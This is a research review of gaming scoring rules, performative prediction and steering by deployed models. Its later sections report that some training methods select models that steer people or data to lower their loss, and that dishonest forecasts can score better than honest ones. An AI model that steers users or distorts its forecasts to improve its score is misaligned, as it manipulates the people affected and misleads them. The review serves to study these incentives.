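Banerjee and colleagues suggest that only televisions were affected because they were easy to hide and families had more to gain from hiding them. A family can put a television under a cloth, but an interviewer walking through the house can see its rooms and toilet. A SIM card is even easier to hide, but hiding it would have helped less. By the researchers' calculations, if the formula had counted televisions, denying that they owned one would have raised many owners' chances of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.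 Families did not know these numbers, but they may have sensed that a flat-screen television makes a household look well off.

The experiment did not measure how many families hid things during the census itself, when benefits were at stake. It also does not rule out that people would go without a possession under a simpler rule. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, at first chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof. A family could easily work out that rule and would then have a strong reason to keep the thatch. The Indonesian formula used 34 housing characteristics and possessions, so giving up any one of them was unlikely to be worthwhile.

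### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

It is harder to lie to an app that records what a phone does. Such apps are common in Kenya, where lenders use them to offer small loans based on how applicants use their phones. In 2018, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had one of these loans. Borrowers can still game these apps. One spent several months testing a lender's system with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

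Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built a similar app and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them. In one week, for example, a participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as a high earner. Changing how you use your phone for a week doesn't make you richer, so any change people made in response to this offer was gaming.

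The aim was to design a rule that would still work after people had responded to it. If a rule pays β cents per phone call, someone who makes d more calls than usual gains βd cents. The model assumes that the effort costs them ½cd² cents, so each extra call is harder to fit in than the one before. The gain minus the cost is greatest when d = β/c, so a higher reward β leads to more extra calls and a higher c leads to fewer.

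The same calculation works for many behaviours at once. Let x be a list of someone's usual behaviours, such as calls and texts per week, and β a list of the rewards for each. The costs form a table C, which can also record whether changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. In response to the rule, the person moves from x to

x + C⁻¹β,

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C and does the job of dividing by c.

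Now let y be the payment that a person ought to get, based on their actual income, and α a fixed amount that everyone receives. Standard training chooses α and β to make the average of (y − α − βx)² as small as possible. The strategy-robust method instead minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))².

The rewards now appear twice, because they determine both what the rule pays for a behaviour and how far people change it.

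Björkegren and colleagues needed to know C to use this formula, so they measured it by paying people to change their behaviour. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did. In others, the researchers offered a reward for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few offers were penalties instead. Because the offers were random, differences in behaviour showed how people responded to each offer.

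A reward of one cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. A reward of one cent for each person they called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people a week. The estimate for texts is uncertain, with a standard error of 16, but overall there was strong evidence that people changed the behaviours they were paid for. If one cent adds 25 texts, c is about 1/25, or 0.04. The full estimation gave values of c of 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call.

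Rewards for one behaviour sometimes affected another. People who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were too uncertain to be useful, so the researchers treated them as zero.

### The strategy-robust rule

To predict income, the standard method produced a rule that paid 0.625 cents per call made and deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. The formula predicts that a typical person would respond by making about 1.3 more calls and sending 11 fewer texts a week. The strategy-robust rule paid 0.542 cents per call but deducted only 0.107 cents per text, so the expected response was 1.1 more calls and 3 fewer texts. It also replaced a small reward for texts received with a small deduction for evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

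A special method is needed mainly because some people respond more than others. If everybody cut their texts by 11, all the payments would rise by the same amount, and the researchers could subtract it from α. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, and most of this variation was unrelated to the technical skills that participants reported. A low number of texts might therefore mean that someone has a high income, or just that they are good at gaming the score.

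People also differed most in the behaviours that were easiest to change, so the strategy-robust method tends to give these less weight. It doesn't always drop them, because they may contain useful information. In simulations with the Kenyan data, the method did better than a simpler approach that excluded the most easily changed behaviours. It can give such a behaviour more weight if the people who find it easy to change tend to be the ones the rule is meant to identify.

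In principle, a scoring rule that ignores gaming can perform very badly. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show this, the standard rule had an average loss of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. The strategy-robust rule had an average loss of 7.3 on the training data and 6.9 once people responded. It fits the training data much worse because it is designed for data from after deployment.

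### What disclosure cost

In the final part of the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues used both kinds of rule to predict several characteristics, including income, intelligence and marital status. They randomly chose each participant's rule and whether the participant could see it. People who could see it got the exact formula in plain language and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The others knew only what the app was meant to predict and how much they could win.

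The table gives the typical error in the payments, measured as the square root of the average squared difference between what people received and what they should have received.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed strategy-robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's, which is the right comparison for an organisation considering a switch from a secret standard rule to a disclosed, robust one. Disclosing the strategy-robust rule increased its own error by about 11%.

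The 9.3% figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The estimate in the 2020 version of the paper was about 8%. The strategy-robust rules were clearly more accurate than the other disclosed rules when the researchers pooled all the predictions, but for income alone the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

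These percentages are hard to apply elsewhere, partly because phone use predicted people's characteristics poorly. It explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so most of the error would have been there even without gaming. A lender with better data would start from a smaller error, so the same amount of gaming could raise it by a larger percentage.

The other is the choice of what to predict. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they favoured characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, and acknowledge that this tends to select cases where gaming matters more than usual. Each rule also lasted only a week, which gave people little time to find better tricks or share them.

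### Why the responses differed

The three studies measured different things, so ranking them by the size of the response makes no sense. They are more useful for comparing how people could change a record and what they knew about the rule.

| Country | Who could change the record | What it took | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Officials, and families at interview | Typing or giving a false answer | Officials knew the whole formula from 1997 |
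| Indonesia | Families at interview | Hiding a possession or denying it | The questions, but not the formula |
| Kenya | Phone users | Using the phone differently all week | Either the whole rule or only its purpose |

Only the Kenyan experiment varied people's knowledge of the rule while keeping the reward the same. When people could see the rule, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded. When they could not, about 61% were in the opposite direction, though most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. For instance, people offered money for looking like high earners seem to have sent more texts, even though the rule deducted money for each one.

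Keeping a scoring rule secret doesn't ensure that people will behave naturally, because they may still act on a guess about it. In a 2025 paper in PNAS, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse reported that people present themselves as more analytical when they believe an AI is assessing them. If the assessment doesn't reward this, a job applicant who hides a warm or intuitive side gains nothing, and the employer gets a less accurate picture.

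How hard it is to change a record depends heavily on who controls the data. A phone user in Kenya had to make a real call to add one to the total, and an Indonesian family had to hide a television. In Colombia, somebody with access to the files could lower thousands of scores with one set of invented answers. The standard model of gaming, in which each person spends effort or money to change their own features, fits the Colombian case poorly, because the people who gained benefits did not need to do anything and those who changed the records wanted votes.

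Larger rewards also produce larger responses. In Kenya, behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment per action, as the formula assumes, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. In Colombia, the stakes that mattered were the politicians', so the jump was larger where elections were close. An organisation that considers only what a score is worth to the people being scored could miss the strongest motive for tampering.

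### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Secrecy may limit gaming, but people who know nothing about a rule will find it hard to challenge its mistakes. The European Union's data protection law also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. The field evidence helps show how much accuracy an organisation would lose by being more open.

In Colombia, the jump appeared as soon as the formula got out, but the formula went to the officials who controlled the records, and much of the tampering seems to have happened on their side. This makes the case a weaker argument for secrecy than the timing suggests. A government could publish a formula and still prevent this kind of fraud by separating data entry from local politics and checking for repeated answers. Hiding the formula from the public would leave the same weakness as in Colombia if the people who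 enter the data still knew it.

Explanations can also be partial. The questions on Indonesia's form are public, and only the formula is secret. A family that learns it has been wrongly recorded as owning a television can correct the mistake without knowing how many points a television is worth. Revealing the questions has a drawback too, since the television question alone led some families to deny owning one. But the effect was temporary, and there was no sign that anybody gave up a television.

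The Kenyan participants had far more information than this. They knew the exact reward for every behaviour and could try out different numbers on a calculator. The 9.3% is therefore the loss from nearly complete openness. A general explanation might cause a smaller loss, but the experiment did not test anything between full disclosure and none.

An organisation can estimate in advance how much disclosing its scoring rules would raise their error. Using only measurements from the first part of the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues predicted that disclosing the strategy-robust rules would raise the error by 9.8%, very close to the 9.3% they later observed. But for the standard rules, the same model predicted an error of $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. So a forecast that openness would ruin an existing system should be tested in a small trial before anyone relies on it.

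People's guesses can sometimes replace months of paid experiments. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to different rewards. The correlation between the guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30. Still, in simulations where people could see the rule used to score them, a rule based on the guesses predicted income much better than the standard rule did, and predicted intelligence about as well.

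## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has changed?

The researchers in Kenya measured how people would respond before they chose a scoring rule. Organisations more often deploy a model without that step, wait until its predictions get worse, and retrain it on newer data. If the model helped change those data, the retrained version will change them again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked whether the model eventually stops changing under repeated retraining, and how good it is if it does.

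### The distribution map

A trained model is defined by a list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that appear once an organisation deploys the model with parameters θ, meaning the features and labels of the people it scores. They call the rule that gives D(θ) for each θ the distribution map. It has the same role as the curve R in the election example, but it gives a whole population of cases instead of a single vote share. The map doesn't specify why the data change, so it covers strategic classification as a special case.

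Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of the model θ on a case z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

Here θ appears twice, because it determines both the predictions and the cases. (The rewards appeared twice in the strategy-robust formula for the same reason.) Retraining takes only the predictions into account. It treats the data from the current model, θₜ, as fixed and looks for the model that fits them best:

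θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has changed gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of the available models. When predictions have no effect on the data, the two conditions are the same.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin has a mark X, which is either +1 or −1, and its chance of landing heads is

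½ + μX + εθX.

The model predicts a ½ + θX chance of heads. Its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The number μ is the effect the mark has regardless of the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. A loan can behave like this coin if a favourable forecast gets the borrower a low interest rate, which makes the loan easier to repay.

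Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. We can follow only the coins marked +1, because those marked −1 mirror them. If every forecast is 50%, the +1 coins land heads 70% of the time, and ordinary training gives θ = 0.2, a forecast of 70%. Deploying this model raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining then gives θ = 0.24, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and the next round gives θ = 0.248. With further rounds, θ approaches 0.25. At that value the model predicts 75% and the coins land heads 75% of the time, so the model is stable.

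It is not optimal, because θ = 0.333 has a lower performative risk. If p is the true chance of heads, the average loss is p(1 − p) plus the squared difference between p and the forecast. Even a perfect forecast would leave a loss of p(1 − p), because nobody can tell how a particular coin will land.

| Model | θ | Forecast | True chance | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from a wrong forecast | Performative risk |
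|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.183 |

The optimal model predicts 0.833 when the true chance is 0.767, so it is miscalibrated, meaning that its forecasts don't match how often the event happens. It still has a lower loss than the stable model because a higher forecast makes heads more likely, and lopsided coins are easier to predict. Compared with the stable model, its loss from uncertainty is 0.0086 lower and its loss from inaccuracy is 0.0044 higher. This is a small case of steering, which lowers loss by moving outcomes towards the prediction.

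For other values, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), so the gap between them grows as the coin becomes more responsive.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data do not respond too strongly and the loss is well behaved. The theorem uses three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance r apart, their data are at most εr apart. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that cases would have to move to turn one set into the other.
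- Strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its lowest point. If γ is large, a small change in the data moves the best model only slightly.
- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.

Suppose two models are a distance r apart. Their data are then at most εr apart, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεr. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the best models for the two sets of data are at most (εβ/γ)r apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together. So if ε < γ/β, retraining from any starting point θ₀ converges to the same stable point θ_PS, and after k rounds

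‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖,

where the double bars stand for distance.

For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so each round multiplies the remaining distance by 0.2. With a factor of 0.9, it would take 22 rounds to remove 90% of the distance. A bank that has to wait a year each round to see who repays would need 22 years.

A second theorem limits how far a stable point can be from an optimum:

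‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where θ_PO is an optimal model and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a case. If θ for the coin runs from 0 to 0.5, which keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%, L is 1 and the limit is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083.

This is reassuring only when ε is small. Fybish and Susnjak warn that retraining can converge to a stable point that is far from optimal, or even to the one with the highest performative risk. For example, suppose the mark on a different coin has no effect of its own (μ = 0), ε is 0.8, and θ can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The theorem still applies, and retraining leads to θ = 0, a forecast of 50% for every coin. This forecast is exactly right, but its performative risk is 0.25, the highest of any available model. With θ = 0.5, the model predicts heads with certainty for coins marked +1, the true chance is 90%, and the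 risk is only 0.1. Retraining from there lowers the forecast to 90%, then 82%, then 75.6%, and the risk rises each time.

Kabra and Patel (2024) proved in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* that retraining can miss the optimum even when the data change in simple ways, and that the problem gets worse when each round uses a limited sample. They consider the name "performatively stable" misleading because it describes where one procedure stops, and other procedures can also reduce performative risk.

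### When retraining does not settle

For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues found cases where retraining never converges if the condition fails. This can happen when a small change in the prediction causes a large change in the outcome, as at the school that gives tutors to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%. A model trained on pupils without tutors predicts 50%, so they all get tutors and 80% graduate. The retrained model predicts 80%, so the school withdraws the tutors and 50% graduate. The cycle can repeat forever because no prediction stays correct once the school acts on it.

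Retraining can also fail to settle when the response is smooth but too strong. In the invented election, the candidate lost half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeded 50%. A pollster who kept publishing the latest result as the next forecast would publish 52%, 51%, 51.5% and 51.25%, approaching the correct 51⅓%. If the candidate instead lost a point and a half for every point above 50%, the forecasts would be 52%, 49%, 53.5% and 46.75%, swinging more widely each time. A forecast of 50.8% would come true, but this procedure moves the forecasts away from it.

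Even a very weak response can keep retraining from settling if the loss has no curvature. Suppose θ can be anything from −1 to 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is a hundredth of θ. If y is slightly above zero, the best model is −1. Deploying it makes y slightly negative, so the best model is now 1. Retraining jumps between the two extremes and never reaches the stable point at 0. Smoothness also matters, because without it a tiny change in the data can greatly change the slope of the loss and move the best model a long way.

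Each new version of such a system would look accurate on its training data and then do badly once deployed. The people running the system might blame outside events and retrain more often, which would only speed up the cycle.

A common remedy is to add a penalty for large parameters to the loss, which increases γ and can force retraining to converge. But a heavy penalty on the coin model would pull θ towards zero, and retraining would quickly settle on forecasts close to 50%. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that such penalties may remove the useful stable points. It also proves that a cleverer procedure won't always help for models with many parameters, because once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. This holds even with a squared loss and data that change in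 proportion to changes in the model. A separate result shows that the number of training rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Both results are about the worst case, so finding a stable point may be much easier in particular systems.

### What one deployment can show

An organisation can check whether a model is stable by deploying it once, collecting the new data, and training the best model for them. If that model does no better on the new data than the one already in use, the one in use is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model.

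Whether a model is optimal depends on data that nobody has seen yet. When the coin model is at its stable point, forecasts and results are both 75%. On these data, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.194, worse than the stable model's 0.1875, so a standard comparison would reject it. An analyst who took over the optimal model would see forecasts of 83.3% but results of 76.7%, and would retrain it. Retraining would change θ to 0.267 and raise the performative risk from 0.183 to 0.186.

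Knowing the sensitivity would narrow the search. After deploying the stable model, the organisation can calculate every other model's loss on the current data. If it knows that ε is 0.2, it also knows that deploying another model can lower that model's loss by at most 0.2 times its distance from the current one. For models with θ below 0.05 or above 0.45, even the largest possible reduction would leave the loss above the stable model's, so the organisation can rule them out without deploying them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe search methods based on this idea.

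To estimate ε, the organisation would have to deploy at least two models. The chance of heads rises by one percentage point between θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.25, and the organisation would need about 15,000 coins marked +1 under each model to distinguish that rise from luck. The chance rises by ten points between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, so about 140 such coins under each model would be enough. Comparing models that are further apart therefore takes fewer cases, but when the cases are people, it may mean making decisions about them with a poor model.

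Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a general version of this approach, which is to deploy a range of models, fit an equation for the distribution map to the results, and find the model with the lowest performative risk according to the equation. The answer can be wrong because the sample was too small or the equation had the wrong form.

### Worlds with memory

The basic framework assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use, so the same model must produce the same data whenever it is deployed. Colombia's poverty score did not fit this assumption, because the jump at the cutoff appeared only years after the formula came into use, and then grew.

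Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extended the theory in 2022 to cases in which people respond gradually. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the new data then depend on the previous data as well as on the model. If half the coins respond to a new model in each period and the rest carry on as before, the chance of heads reaches 72% after the first deployment instead of 74%. If the organisation retrains every period, the chance rises to 73.2% and then 73.9%. It still approaches 75%, but each round closes 40% of the gap instead of 80%. Anyone who measured the model's effect after one period would find only half of it.

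Under conditions similar to the earlier ones, retraining still converges, now to a stable pair of a model and data that have stopped changing. The upper bound on the distance from the long-run optimum rises to 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)), where ε covers the response to past data as well as to the model. The extension can describe a jump that grows over several years, but not the leak that started it, because the leak changed how people respond to the same formula.

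Slow responses also make it harder to choose a model. The model that works best in the long run may do badly while people are still adjusting, which for loan applicants could take years. If an organisation can learn only from real deployments, finding a good model may take too long to be practical, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The definition of sensitivity compares models by their parameters, which most people never see. Two neural networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions, giving people no reason to react to them differently. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore models the data as depending on a model's predictions. This also makes the theory more useful for neural networks, because the loss only has to be strongly convex in the predictions. The original theorem required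 strong convexity in the parameters, which neural networks rarely satisfy.

A cutoff does not always make the response jump. In the tutor example, all the pupils had the same predicted chance, so they crossed the 60% line together. If their predicted chances were spread out, a slight change in the model would move only a few of them across, and the data as a whole would change gradually.

It is less clear whether real responses are weak enough for the theorem to apply. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on the credit records of 18,357 people, but they had to make up how those people would respond. They assumed that people changed three of the ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, from x to x − εθ, and that this had no effect on who defaulted. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large.

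By their figures, the theorem guarantees convergence in this simulation only if ε is below about 0.02, and only one of the values they tried, 0.01, was low enough. At 0.01, a feature with a weight of 1 in the model would change by only a hundredth of its standard deviation. The theorem's condition may be stricter than necessary. A variant of retraining that takes one small training step per round also converged for small values of ε, even though none of those values met the condition for the variant's own convergence guarantee.

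The theorem also assumes that the organisation sees all the data its model produces. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues need ε to be half as large, and the number of cases their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of recorded facts about each person. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when an organisation trains a model on its existing users and then applies it to a wider population. In the worst case, existing users respond in ways that make the model's predictions true, while everyone else responds in ways that make them false. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They illustrate the limits with real data on jobseekers assigned to training with the help of predictions.

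Most of the evidence is still theoretical or simulated. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying many models in the real world. Researchers usually take a real data set and add an invented reaction, often the one from strategic classification. Fybish and Susnjak found that many of the proposed methods had been tried only on theoretical models or synthetic data. Newer work has done more to extend the theorems than to test them. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers groups of organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. Its results also require sensitivity to be small, and its tests use simulated reactions and images of handwritten digits.

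The Kenyan experiment is probably the closest thing to a measured map, because its estimates came from real responses to random rewards. But they greatly overstated the error of the standard rules after disclosure. This is a reason to be careful with any optimum that depends on an estimated map, particularly if the optimum is far from the rules people have already experienced.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for equilibrium itself. It argues that all applied machine learning is performative, and that institutions should respond by staying continuously involved. The objection is strongest in cases like Colombia, where the map itself changed. But an institution that stays involved still has to interpret its data, and the theory is useful here because it shows that a close match between predictions and outcomes does not mean the model is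 good.

Fybish and Susnjak consider automatic retraining reasonable for music recommendations, where a model's influence on its own data does little harm. For bail decisions or credit scores, they advise against it and want people to redesign the model around its purpose.

### Who gains at the stable point?

Suppose the coins are jobseekers, heads means finding work, and an employment office gives most of its help to people with good forecasts. Equal numbers of people are marked +1 and −1. If everyone had the same forecast, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would find work. At the stable point, the figures are 75% and 25%, and at the performative optimum they are 76.7% and 23.3%. The total number who find work stays the same. The loss falls because the gap between the groups widens, and a correctly predicted failure counts for as much as a correctly predicted success.

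Now suppose that the office gives most of its help to people with poor forecasts, so that ε is −0.2. Retraining again converges, with 66.7% of the first group and 33.3% of the second finding work. This model is as stable and well calibrated as the earlier one, but its performative risk is 0.222, compared with 0.1875 when the office gives most of its help to those who need it least.

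## Can a system become more accurate by steering people?

At the employment office that gives most of its help to people with good forecasts, the model's loss falls because its forecasts steer the two groups of jobseekers further apart. The possible gain from steering depends on how far the operator can change what people do. Whether a system will steer depends largely on how its developers train it and choose between versions.

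### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split a model's performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a possible replacement, and R(φ, θ) the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [ R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ) ].

The first part is the loss the replacement would have if nobody reacted to it. Ordinary training makes this part small, and Hardt and colleagues call that learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by people's reactions, and steering makes it negative. In the coin example, the optimal model has a higher loss than the stable one on the first part, and a lower loss overall only because the coins' reaction lowers its loss by 0.011.

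A video platform that predicts how long people will watch could become more accurate by learning their tastes. It could also make viewing easier to predict by recommending addictive videos and rewarding creators for making every video alike.

Performative power measures how far the operator could push people. Let z(u) be the current data about person u, and z_f(u) the data that would appear if the operator took action f, such as deploying a new model. Performative power is

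P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

An investigator chooses which data to use and how to measure distance. If the data are minutes spent watching a certain kind of video, and the most powerful change to the recommendations would alter this by an average of 12 minutes per person, then P is 12 minutes. The investigator doesn't need to know the operator's motives or competitors. An experiment that tries only one action gives a lower bound on P, because another action might have a larger effect.

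A firm with little performative power can do little better by steering people than by learning to predict them. All its models would produce nearly the same data, so the part in brackets is always close to zero. Suppose the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data. Every model's data are within P of the current data, so any two models' data are at most 2P apart, and switching between them changes a model's loss by at most 2LP. This error can arise once for the model that ordinary training picks and once for the best possible model, so the first model's performative risk is at most 4LP above the second's. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering can lower the average loss by at most 0.04. This is only an upper limit, and even a powerful firm may find that none of the changes it can cause makes people easier to predict.

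Alternatives reduce this power. Applicants to the college would spend up to 10 units of effort on a place. If another college offers them a place worth 7 units for no effort, they will spend at most 3 on the first. Hardt and colleagues proved that when two firms offer interchangeable services, each firm's power can fall to zero, because anyone asked for more effort by one firm goes to the other. Their model assumes that people switch freely. Personalised rules increase a firm's power, because it can push each person as far as that person will go. By this reasoning, a public benefits office has unusually great power, because claimants can't go elsewhere.

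### How many clicks can a search engine move?

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service by moving rivals down its search results and showing its own in a prominent box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension to measure this.

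Whenever one of the 85 participants searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. It left some pages unchanged, and on others it swapped two of the top three results or hid the advertisements and shopping boxes. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers dropped records that the extension could not read reliably and each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently at the start. This left 45,625 clicks.

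Google's top result normally got 43% of the clicks. The same result got 24% when the extension moved it down one place, and lost more than half its clicks when moved down two. Because the arrangement was random, these differences come from the result's position, not its quality. The European Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

Boxes and advertisements also took clicks. The next table covers searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

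| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add a box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add a box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add a box and advertisements, and move the result down one place | 66% |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate how this could affect a price-comparison site. If 80% of its visits come from Google, and 70% of those come while it is in the top two results, the site could lose about 30% of all its visitors after a change like the last one in the table.

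Quality still affected clicks, because Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than other results did there. But whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so if a search engine were trained on clicks, the click data would support almost any order it had already shown. This is an observation in real users of the echo chamber of performative stability.

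The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone, and the Bing figures come from only about 600 searches. The experiment measures how far Google could move clicks, but it does not show that Google makes its predictions more accurate by moving them.

Since then, many search pages have begun to open with an answer written by AI. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with such an answer and in 15% of visits to pages without one. The gap may partly reflect which kinds of question Google answers this way. In late 2024, The Washington Post ran a randomised test on its own site, showing AI answers above the search results to 10,922 of 37,561 readers. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), the answers made readers' collective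 attention more diverse and led them to consume more shared information.

Rearranging content can change people's opinions as well as what they click next. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on the social network X in which switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions.

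### When an honest forecast has the highest loss

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast, p, of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows the average loss, measured as squared error, for this forecast and some others.

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from a wrong forecast | Total |
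|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In general, the total is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is highest at p = 0.5. The honest forecast therefore has the highest loss of any forecast the newspaper could publish.

Squared error normally encourages honesty because it is a "strictly proper scoring rule", which means that if forecasts can't affect the event, forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. For an event with a fixed chance of 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected loss of 0.16 and a forecast of 0% has a loss of 0.20. In the bank example, a forecast of 0% also has a loss of 0.20, but the honest alternative is now 50%, with a loss of 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% also have the same expected loss, although the second makes a run four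 times as likely.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing to another strictly proper rule does not remove the problem. For every such rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast would come true but a different one scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

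The size of the problem depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. If the self-consistent forecast is 50%, as for the bank, reporting it honestly gives the lowest loss as long as the true chance moves by less than half a point per point of forecast. Further from 50%, a weaker reaction is enough to give a distorted forecast a lower loss. In the coin example, the chance of heads moved by only a fifth of a point per point of forecast, and distortion still lowered the loss.

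AI forecasters now roughly match professional ones, so their forecasts may come to carry more influence.

### Which training methods find the incentive?

A forecast of 0% has a lower loss than one of 50%, but this affects a model only if its training compares the two. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reported the first tests of when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the training method would not find it.

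In the first test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so zero is the best prediction for both if the model ignores its effect on later rounds. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The model can therefore make its next task easier by taking a larger loss now.

In the second test, a system plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers the system's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a whole point in the next. Training counts only the current round, so a system that passes the test should never learn to cooperate.

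Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often failed, particularly with large populations and frequent replacement. Models that happened to predict above 0.5 had an easier task in later rounds, so they scored better and were more likely to be copied. The method therefore selected for steering, even though each model's own training did not account for the future.

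Q-learning, a simpler method, also failed in three of five runs, in which the system kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that come with it. A system that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current rewards are high, and the method can wrongly credit them to the current choice.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people used the service more or less often depending on how interesting they found its top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, so testing a weaker one would not have revealed it.

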